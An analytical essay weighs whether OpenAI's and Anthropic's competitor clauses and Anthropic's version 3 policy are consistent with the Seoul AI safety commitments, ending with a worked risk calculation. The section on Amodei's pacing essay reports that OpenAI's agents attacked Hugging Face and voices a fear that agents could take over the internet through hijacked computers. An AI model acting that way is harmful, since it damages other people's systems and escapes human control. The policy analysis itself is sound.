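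OpenAI justifies section 4.3 by pointing out that a careless rival could raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. But if "risks" in paragraph IV meant the total risk from all companies' models, a rival's release could push that total over OpenAI's threshold. No safeguard on OpenAI's model would bring it back down, so the pledge would require OpenAI to stop altogether. The defence of the clause works only if "risks" means the risk that the company's own model adds, and the signatories did not specify that meaning either.

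The word "pre-defined" gives critics a stronger argument. Companies set thresholds in advance to avoid deciding how much danger is acceptable while they are under pressure to release a model. A competitor clause loosens the requirements after a rival has acted, when that pressure is greatest.

The best reply is that a company can define a conditional rule in advance too. Its framework might require refusals, monitoring and identity checks for a certain kind of model, but only refusals and monitoring once a rival has released an equally capable model without any protection. Anyone could read both parts of the rule beforehand. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has written such a rule. They have defined in advance when they may loosen their requirements, but not how far. OpenAI could "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires, and under the 2024 footnote Anthropic "might decide to lower"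 them.

The pledge also covers development, where a rival's conduct is a weaker excuse. If a rival has released an unprotected model, a terrorist turned away by one company can use the rival's model instead, but some of the danger from an unreleased model does not depend on who else has one. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical models, which need safeguards even during development, has to withstand misaligned models (ones that do not behave as their developers intend) as well as malicious people. A rival's misaligned model adds a second source of danger without making OpenAI's any safer.

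OpenAI's clause can accommodate this point. It requires the company to conclude that weaker precautions would leave the overall risk unchanged, which it could hardly do for precautions against a misaligned model. Anthropic's footnote has no such condition, even though the safeguards it lets the company lower include the security that Anthropic required before it could continue training.

In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, the companies promise to adhere to the commitments in paragraphs I to V and agree to keep reviewing their internal governance. A company may therefore rewrite its framework, and even weaken it, as long as the new one still does what those five paragraphs require. Some critics describe the promise more broadly. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American companies promised to "maintain and adhere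 to" their frameworks. Under that description, any weakening of a framework would break the promise.

### The case for consistency

Each company sets its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, describes them as the levels at which risks "would be deemed by it" (the company) to be intolerable. The commitments would not have stopped a company from choosing lenient thresholds at the outset, so a defender of the clauses can fairly ask why it may not adopt them later, when circumstances have changed.

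Paragraph II limits this freedom a little, because the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. At the end of the summit, 27 countries agreed only to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. An agreement on the thresholds themselves would have narrowed the companies' choice.

The larger problem for defenders is that the clauses change the safeguards a company requires once a model has crossed a published threshold, not the threshold itself. The weapons thresholds in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2024 policy have baselines fixed to a date, so a rival's new model does not affect whether a model has crossed them.

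To argue that the clauses fit the pledge, a defender has to treat the level of remaining risk that a company will accept as the Seoul threshold. OpenAI describes this as risk it has "sufficiently" minimised, and Anthropic's 2024 policy describes it as an "acceptable" level. Neither company put a figure on it. This is a weakness in the frameworks, but it lets a defender argue that the acceptable level always depended partly on what rivals were doing, and it leaves a critic with no fixed limit to cite in reply.

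The closing definitions in the Seoul text are more useful to a defender of the clauses. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". An estimate of a model's risk could reasonably depend on whether attackers have an equally good alternative. The list is also open-ended, and the signatories could have closed it if they had wanted to stop companies from taking rivals into account.

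One reply from critics is that lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. On that reading, the phrase would not cover a rival's model, because capabilities, safeguards and deployment contexts are all facts about the company's own model and how people use it. But the list also includes "estimates of risk", which is broad enough to weaken this reply.

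The better reply rests on what the signatories added straight afterwards: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." To assess a threshold that depends on rivals, somebody has to find out what those rivals have built and how they protect it.

The difficulty depends on the trigger. If a rival publishes a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards, outside testers can confirm it in days. If the rival keeps the model in-house, hardly anyone outside that company can check its capabilities or its security. A threshold that depends on a rival being "on track" to build something, as in Anthropic's footnote, is even harder to assess, because the assessor would have to judge a forecast. The signatories did not specify who should be able to make the assessment, and a defender could say it is enough if the company can. But Anthropic expects to often lack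 the necessary information about its competitors. The requirement therefore leaves room for a clause that depends on public releases, but very little for one that depends on rivals' private work.

The last argument for consistency rests on the update sentence and is stronger than it may first appear. The companies reserved the right to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" for meeting the three outcomes. The pledge is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading it is one of those approaches, and a company may change it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

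This argument has several difficulties. The signatories gave "the evolving state of the science" as the reason why approaches might change, and a rival's poor behaviour is not a scientific finding. That objection is not decisive, because the phrase explains the permission without clearly limiting it. A stronger objection is that the approaches must be "to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3", and those outcomes do not change. Under Outcome 1, companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks when developing and deploying their frontier AI models". A company that found a better way to test for dangerous abilities, or replaced a halt with something equally protective, would still be meeting that outcome. It is much harder to argue that a company is managing a risk effectively if it judges the risk intolerable and goes ahead anyway.

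Under the literal reading, a company could drop the pledge by publishing its reasons. It could also drop paragraphs I to III in the same way, and the signatories would have promised little more than to explain themselves. Some defenders might accept this because the commitments are voluntary, but that only means that nobody forced the companies to make them. The more sensible reading is that companies may change how they set, test and apply their thresholds but may not use the update sentence to go ahead when risks exceed them.

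The sentence also has a condition, which the companies have met to varying degrees. OpenAI listed section 4.3 in its change log as a step to "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and gave its reasons in the section itself. Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 lists eleven changes, but the broader exception for competitors is not among them, so readers had to find it in the footnote. Anthropic was far more open about version 3.0. It published a post about that version on the day it took effect (Anthropic 2026), and the policy's change log refers readers to the post for the thinking behind the changes. Anthropic also keeps a public list of the policy's versions, and four of the eight listed up to May 2026 come with a marked-up copy showing the changes.

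### Applying the arguments to OpenAI's section 4.3

Suppose a rival releases a model with High biological capability and no safeguards. OpenAI protects its own comparable model with trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks. It confirms what the rival has done, announces an adjustment and drops the identity checks.

A critic would call this a clear breach. OpenAI had judged that it needed all three safeguards to minimise the risk sufficiently. Its model is as capable as before and easier to misuse, so the residual risk has risen. Nothing in paragraph IV allows the limit to rise with it.

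Strictly speaking, though, the pledge does not apply, because it covers cases in which mitigations "cannot be applied" and OpenAI could have kept the identity checks. The relevant rule is in the sentence before the pledge, which has companies proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". That sentence gives critics of section 4.3 a stronger basis than the pledge does. The two belong together in any case, since it would make no sense to stop a company that cannot protect its model but allow one that chooses not to.

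Defenders can make a good case by citing the condition that the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Anyone who would have failed OpenAI's identity checks can already use the rival's model, so dropping the checks hardly makes an attack more likely. OpenAI would still refuse dangerous requests and monitor its users, which the rival does not do. If the purpose of a threshold is to prevent catastrophes, the adjustment does not defeat that purpose.

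OpenAI's condition limits how much an adjustment may raise the overall risk, whereas paragraph IV limits how high the risk from the model itself may be. OpenAI could therefore leave the overall risk almost unchanged while the risk from its own model exceeded the limit. The two tests give the same answer only if the threshold applies to added risk. In that case, an adjustment that adds almost none stays safely below the threshold, and there is little reason to object to the clause. Whether section 4.3 is compatible with the Seoul commitments therefore depends mainly on how companies should count risk.

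The clause's disclosure conditions would also help outsiders assess whether there had been a breach, since they would at least know that something had changed and could challenge the claim.

Even without the competitor clause in section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had exceeded its own limit. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but the chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI sets no level of risk above which its leadership must refuse to accept it.

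The clause would be much harder to defend for a model at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI's rule is to halt development. That rule is very close to what the pledge requires. If OpenAI relied on a rival's conduct to end such a halt early, it would be using the clause in the situation for which the signatories wrote the pledge, since the words "in the extreme" can hardly refer to anything milder.

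### Anthropic's 2024 footnote

Anthropic attached the competitor footnote in version 2.0 to the rule for changing the policy. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. The footnote therefore suits the update sentence quite well, because it reads as a warning that Anthropic might one day amend its policy rather than as a standing permission to depart from it.

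Until Anthropic made such an amendment, the main text applied in full, and a company that followed it would have kept the pledge. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company would use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was not possible, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of similar or greater ability until the required security was in place.

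Anthropic said it might lower its Required Safeguards after an amendment, but its policy defines them as those intended to bring risk down to acceptable levels. If Anthropic lowered them, the risk from its models would presumably no longer be acceptable by its own definition. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in the footnote, where it says it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, "including ours", and press the US government for regulation to bring that risk to acceptable levels. Such regulation would be unnecessary if the risk were already acceptable.

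A defender can reply that the unacceptable risk in this passage is the total from all developers, of which Anthropic's share would be slight. Anthropic justifies the footnote on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". But it assumes this follows from the situation, and it did not promise to assess the effect on overall risk in each case, as OpenAI must before adjusting anything. The rival's actions did have to "pose a serious risk for the world", which rules out trivial cases, but that condition tests only the rival's model.

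The increase might well not be small, since Anthropic could have had far more users than the careless rival, or a noticeably better model. The clearest problem is the trigger for a rival that is merely on track to cross a threshold. If Anthropic lowers its safeguards three months before such a rival finishes a dangerous model, Anthropic's will be the only poorly protected model of its kind during those months, so all of the risk from it will be added risk. Anthropic could then be over its limit however one counts the risk.

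Anthropic's footnote is therefore harder to reconcile with paragraph IV than OpenAI's section 4.3, although the footnote sets out a better procedure. A defender who wins the argument about added risk has a sound case for OpenAI's clause. Defending the footnote would also require Anthropic to show that the increase in risk was small, which its policy did not oblige it to do.

### Anthropic's version 3

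OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's footnote are both exceptions to a rule that resembles the pledge. In version 3, Anthropic removed the rule.

Anthropic's framework still contains most of what paragraph IV requires. Anthropic names capability thresholds and promises to estimate in each Risk Report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It also promises to report whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether its protections meet the standard it recommends for the industry. But the framework lacks the rule that Anthropic will not go ahead if the remaining risk is too high. Instead, Anthropic makes what it calls a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether a model's benefits justify the risks.

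This is a different kind of test from the one in the Seoul commitments. Under paragraph IV, a company sets a threshold for intolerable risk in advance and stops if it cannot keep the risk below it. After that, benefits play no part in the decision. Under version 3, Anthropic could find that a model posed a serious risk, conclude that the benefits outweighed it and continue.

The difference matters most in a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for novel biological weapons, and it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. A rival with weak safeguards is about to release something similar. If the remaining risk is above the level Anthropic considers intolerable, the pledge requires it to stop both development and deployment, but version 3 does not. Anthropic does promise to delay both activities in two scenarios, but the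 pledge is not limited to particular competitive situations.

Defenders could still argue that Anthropic is free to set its own thresholds and now considers a risk intolerable only when the harm outweighs the benefits. This is hard to reconcile with the pledge's requirements that outsiders or the company should be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached and that companies should give specific examples of intolerable situations. People who weigh harms against benefits in general terms can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's reasoning, and the policy provides for such reviews in some cases, but they would have no defined threshold to measure it against.

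A more careful version of this defence rests on what Anthropic has declined to promise. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to its recommendations for the industry. Those recommendations describe what it would take "to keep catastrophic risks reliably low", and a risk could be higher than "reliably low" without being intolerable. Anthropic could therefore fall short of its recommendations and still keep the pledge. This is correct, but Anthropic has not indicated at what point above "reliably low" a risk becomes intolerable, and paragraph II requires it to.

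Another defence is that the pledge can be binding without appearing in the safety framework. Anthropic has not announced in version 3 that it is withdrawing from the Seoul commitments, so it could keep the pledge alongside the policy. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also made clear that its competitor commitments do not prevent it from pausing in other situations. If the hard case arose and the company stopped, it would have kept the pledge. But paragraph IV also obliges companies to "set out explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold, and a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" is not an explicit process.

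The best defence of version 3 combines the update sentence with Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. If that is right, pausing alone is a poor way to manage risk, and a company that replaces that commitment is still pursuing Outcome 1 in a better way. Anthropic has also published its reasons, as the update sentence requires. This defence is at least coherent, but Outcome 1 is about the risks that arise when companies develop and deploy "their frontier AI models", while Anthropic's argument is about the risk to the world as a whole.

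Anthropic's description of its earlier policy makes the defence even harder. It writes that this policy, which it said helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, promised acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. The company may have promised more in its policy than Seoul required, so this does not prove that the pledge was about absolute risk. But to argue that the pledge had only ever concerned added risk, Anthropic would have to explain why it presented dropping the absolute promise as a change of approach and did not mention Seoul.

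Version 3 is therefore the hardest of the three to reconcile with the pledge. To defend section 4.3, one has to accept a particular way of counting risk. Accepting it is not enough to defend version 3, because the pledge would still require a limit on added risk, and Anthropic has not set one outside the two scenarios.

### Whether an unused clause can break a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". If no company has ever relied on a competitor clause, it is fair to ask what the objection to these clauses is.

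Whether the clauses break the pledge depends on which part of paragraph IV is at issue, because the paragraph contains two kinds of promise. The pledge is about conduct, so a framework's wording cannot break it by itself. A company breaks it by developing or deploying a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. The defenders are therefore right that a company has not broken the pledge if it reserves the right to lower its safeguards but never does so.

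The rest of the paragraph is about what companies put in their frameworks. They agreed to set out processes for going ahead "only if" they assess that the residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If a framework also contains a process for going ahead in other circumstances, the company breaks this promise as soon as it publishes the document, even if no rival ever triggers the clause.

On that basis, Anthropic's footnote is a borderline case. In it, the company said it might amend its process, but the process itself remained strict. OpenAI's section 4.3 is part of the process, so if one counts absolute risk, it has conflicted with paragraph IV since April 2025. In version 3, Anthropic dropped its commitment on absolute risk on 24 February 2026. That change applied at once, whatever its rivals were doing, and only the promises to delay depend on a future event.

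A defender of the clauses might object that this treats an open company worse than a secretive one. A developer could publish a framework with no competitor clause, then quietly lower its safeguards when a rival pulled ahead. It would have broken its promise about conduct, which matters more than the promise it kept about the document. OpenAI and Anthropic have told governments and the public in advance that they might not hold to the stricter standard. That is a good reason to treat a flaw in the document as less serious than a breach in conduct, but it is also a reason for a company that no longer accepts the pledge to say so.

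## The case for openly replacing a pledge that rivals do not keep

Some defenders of version 3 make an argument that does not depend on the Seoul wording. They think an unconditional promise to stop was a mistake, because a company that stopped alone could leave the world in more danger. They also think a company that doubts it would keep such a promise should withdraw it publicly, explain why and offer something better. Anthropic has made this case for its own policy but not for the Seoul pledge, although most of the reasoning would also apply to the pledge.

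### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic describes its difficulty as a collective action problem, in which no single party can secure a good outcome unless others act too. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argues in four steps:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on what many developers do, so society should care about the total risk and not just the risk from one company's models.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards, others can go on training and releasing models without strong ones.
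3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and presumably much of its influence over rivals and governments.

The last step matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a careful developer's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 10, for a total of 12. A pause removes the 2 points. If the developer's research and example had been lowering its rivals' figure by 3 points, that figure rises to 13 and the total risk increases. If they had been lowering it by only 1 point, the total falls to 11. So a lone pause increases the risk only if the company had been reducing its rivals' risk by more than its own models add. Version 3.0 contains no estimate of that reduction.

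Anthropic leaves open the possibility that developers should sometimes stop. It writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments set this up, standards bodies and auditors could review the arguments on a voluntary basis.

In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators' involvement.

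Kaplan's reason, that rivals are moving fast, differs slightly from the argument in Anthropic's policy, which is about rivals with weak safeguards. A competitor can move fast and still have good safeguards. If a rival's speed were enough to release a company from a promise to stop, the promise would hardly ever bind, because there is nearly always a fast rival.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. In his post on version 3, he says he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design. He says he was not reacting to high risk from current models, which he does not think exists, or to the poor prospects for regulation, which he does not consider new.

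The old policy set requirements for the company based on what would make risk low. Karnofsky thinks this worked when the target was difficult but reachable. For example, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) from users seeking help with certain weapons. That took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes they would not have achieved as much without the policy.

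The next set of requirements was much harder. Staff generally understood them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making models resist jailbreaks by those attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as drastically. By his account, staff could either pursue long shots that would probably waste their effort or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not take effect.

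He also thinks the requirements discouraged honest findings about capabilities. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy could force it to stop, at great cost and, he believed, with little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. His account is therefore good firsthand evidence of the pressure, but not evidence that it changed any finding.

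Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" problem, where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

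Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed the exception for competitors. METR's original 2023 proposal allowed for such an exception, but a company using it was supposed to try other ways of reducing the danger first, and to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thinks that in the present climate such an announcement would alarm nobody, and that other developers would learn only that a company can scrap a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. He therefore preferred to revise the policy early, as a matter of principle.

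He can still imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he has little confidence that he could define them well enough in advance to commit the company to a pause.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, especially the loss of the pause commitment, but became more favourable as they studied it. They describe three options that Anthropic had:

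- **Keep the commitment and pause when necessary.** Anthropic would fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Keep the commitment and use the escape clause,** meaning the competitor footnote. Anthropic would then have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
- **Drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures.**

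Some people favor openly replacing the pledge because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they think it gave up less than it seemed to. They also value what Anthropic added. Its Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to go ahead, which they say no other frontier company does in a structured way. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, makes it easier to judge the company's progress. Anthropic also did not lower any protection already in place.

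Despite their support, they think removing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the release would do less damage to its reputation. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway.

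Some people who thought the pause commitment was binding now doubt Anthropic's new promises as well. One critic, quoted in the comments on Karnofsky's post, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Williams and Freund think the company can rebuild trust only by following through on the new policy.

Williams and Freund also expect other companies to follow Anthropic's example. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Even Anthropic's own reports rest largely on self-reporting, since the company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. When Williams and Freund wrote, outside review was required only in narrow circumstances. They conclude that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other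 companies do.

Their case for the third option over the second is weaker than it looks. Under version 3, Anthropic may still justify going ahead by comparing its models with competitors' models, so it still has a reason to conclude that it adds little risk. Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes the comparison harder to abuse, but Anthropic could have added the same approval to the old escape clause.

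The three options also leave out a more modest promise to stop. Karnofsky objects that some of the required safeguards were out of reach, which is a reason to change the requirements rather than to drop the promise to stop altogether. Anthropic could have promised to pause if it failed to maintain protections it knows it can provide. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause even then. They suggest other promises it could make with little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

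They apply their argument from honesty to Anthropic's own policy, but it also applies to the Seoul commitments, which they do not discuss. If it is wrong for a company to leave in place a promise it does not expect to follow, Anthropic should also have told the two governments whether it still accepts paragraph IV.

### Whether a company would be pausing alone

Anthropic's argument applies to a company that stops while its rivals continue. The obvious purpose of making the commitments jointly at Seoul was to ensure that no company had to hold back alone. Critics can therefore say that Anthropic used that problem as a reason to leave an arrangement meant to solve it.

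The usual reply is that the arrangement had already failed. Several signatories had still not published a framework, and some strong rivals never signed. A company can hardly rely on its rivals to stop at thresholds they have not published.

This is a good reply up to a point, but the companies that failed to publish were mostly not Anthropic's main competitors. Its closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had both published frameworks with halting conditions. The missing frameworks also do not show that any signatory went ahead with a model whose risks were too high, which is a different breach from failing to publish.

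The competitor clauses are better evidence that the joint promise was weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each loosen their rules if another did so first, and no outside body could establish which company that was. Anthropic and its rivals each had the same reason to doubt that the others would stop.

A joint promise can work only in some kinds of race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-competitor model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The outcome depends on the gap between the competitors, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. Under some conditions both pause, and under others both race. In other cases, both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other, or the leader pauses while the follower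 sprints to overtake it.

Verifiable promises could help when distrust is the only obstacle, but they would do little about a follower that wants to sprint. Karnofsky thinks the industry is closer to the second situation. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and he does not regard the race as a coordination problem. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's phrase "collective action problem", which suggests that the companies would all gain by holding back together. If Karnofsky is right, the Seoul commitments were unlikely to work however many frameworks companies published, and only binding rules or a change in rivals' beliefs would help. According to the newspaper, the model supports changing beliefs, since the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse.

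Competition law also makes it harder for companies to pause together, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from collaborating on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal publication, thinks the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The Seoul commitments probably avoided most of this risk, since each company made its own promise to governments and chose its own thresholds. An agreement on when all of them would stop would be riskier, which supports Anthropic's view that companies need governments' help.

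A company could also drop an unconditional promise and still offer a joint one. Lawfare quotes a leading company as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company is very probably Anthropic, since the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a pledge that Anthropic made on similar terms in June 2026. The post objects that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. Still, rivals can at least see from a conditional offer what they could gain by stopping. Version 3.0 contained no such offer, only a promise to match competitors that could already show strong safety measures.

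### Whether staying at the frontier lowers risk

The last step of Anthropic's argument depends on the company doing more good at the frontier than it would behind it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to choose it. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

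Amodei also admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, which works better for the leading company even though a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. With the invented figures above, this means Anthropic's presence might raise the risk from its rivals as well as lower it, and a pause would remove both effects. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this point against him, arguing that a company has less reason to race for first if it can set a good example from second place.

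Outsiders have little evidence to settle this. Amodei's account of the recruits is plausible, but it comes from the company whose strategy it supports. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's conclusion is also the profitable one, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that Anthropic made anyone else speed up.

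How much a company loses by holding back depends on how long it does so. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. Even so, Karpf thinks the company was ahead in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in so close a race. Neither step was a full halt, so they do not show that Anthropic could survive a halt lasting years, but they do count against Kaplan's broad claim that unilateral restraint makes no sense when competitors are moving fast.

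### Reports in place of a stopping rule

Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with a promise to explain itself in Risk Reports. Karnofsky thinks these will be more honest than the old assessments because an unwelcome finding no longer triggers a self-imposed penalty. He concedes that the policy does not ensure that the reports will be good. He is counting on committed employees and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports.

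Published reports can be useful. thezvi finds that those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain alarming or embarrassing facts. But he doubts that any reporting requirement could be written so that an unwilling company could not game it, and he points out that publication alone does not force a company to act. A report lowers risk only if it leads somebody, such as a board, a regulator or the public, to act. A stopping rule requires the company itself to act on the finding.

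Karnofsky's point about honesty is a real objection to a rule that a company applies to itself. But it would apply equally to a law, because any serious consequence gives a company a reason to play down its findings. Tax authorities deal with the same incentive by auditing accounts. The natural remedy is to have somebody else make the finding, and Anthropic could have combined a stopping rule with outside assessment. Karnofsky explains that outside review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers were hard to find. That is a fair reason for delay, but it does not show that reports are an adequate substitute in the meantime.

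### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published less than seven months after version 3.0 took effect, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

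Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei made clear that he was not asking anyone to halt.

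Much of this fits the February argument. Amodei still held that restraint has to be shared, and he wanted to gain the time through "a coordinated pacing strategy" so that no company would lose its commercial position. The evaluators would also provide the outside checks that the Seoul commitments left optional. But according to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

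In November Amodei went further and asked for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under his proposal, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. The proposal is close to the Seoul pledge but adds a regulator, and it partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not pressing hard enough for regulation.

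Other parts of Amodei's essays are harder to reconcile with the case for version 3. Anthropic had argued that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei now called existing models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. A company that stopped training new models would still have useful research to do on its current ones for some time, though it might eventually run short of money and staff.

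His rivals' reaction also weakens the claim that a developer would have had to pause alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". The heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. Endorsements commit the companies to little, and all three may have changed their minds only after the summer's events. Even so, the leading developers were more open to joint restraint than Karnofsky's account of the race suggests. On balance, the September essay supports Anthropic's claim that restraint works best when companies share it, but makes it harder to justify the company's decision to drop a shared promise before it had a replacement.

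In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed that companies could build AI safely. But he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", with no condition about rivals. Anthropic's February argument would count against stopping even then, since careless developers would still set the pace. A defender could answer that a company with no hope of making AI safe would have no useful research left to protect. If so, there is some level of danger at which a company should stop whatever its competitors do. In the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to say in advance where that level was.

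## Whether to count a model's own risk or the risk it adds

The defence of OpenAI's competitor clause works only if companies count the risk a model adds to the world rather than the model's own risk. The difference between the two depends on how much of the danger comes from misuse, and on what the people who misuse the model would have done without it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company has set its threshold at a 1% chance per year of severe harm. A rival has released a model with weak safeguards and a risk of 4%. The company's model is equally capable and has a risk of 0.5% with full safeguards and 3% with reduced ones. Each of these risks assumes that the model is the only one of its kind.

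With full safeguards, the company is below its threshold whether it counts absolute or marginal risk. With reduced safeguards, the model's absolute risk is three times the threshold, but its marginal risk could be almost anything from zero to 3 points.

If everyone who misuses the company's model would otherwise have misused the rival's, the release adds almost no risk. The same people carry out the same attacks with a different tool, so the total risk stays at about 4%.

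If the two risks are independent, the total is much higher. The rival's model has a 96% chance of causing no severe harm in a year, and the company's model has a 97% chance. The chance that neither causes severe harm is 0.96 × 0.97, or 93.12%, which leaves a total risk of 6.88%. The release adds 2.88 percentage points, so the company is well over its threshold even if it counts only added risk.

In between, some share of the company's risk merely replaces the rival's. If that share is *s*, the release adds 2.88 × (1 − *s*) points:

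| Share of the company's risk that replaces the rival's | Total risk | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.88% | 2.88 points |
| 50% | 5.44% | 1.44 points |
| 65% | 5.01% | 1.01 points |
| 80% | 4.58% | 0.58 points |
| 100% | 4.00% | 0 points |

The addition stays below 1 point only if about 65% or more of the company's risk is replacement. The share must be higher for a more dangerous model, about 90% if the model's risk is 10%. A defender of a competitor clause therefore needs some evidence about this share, as well as evidence that a rival has been careless.

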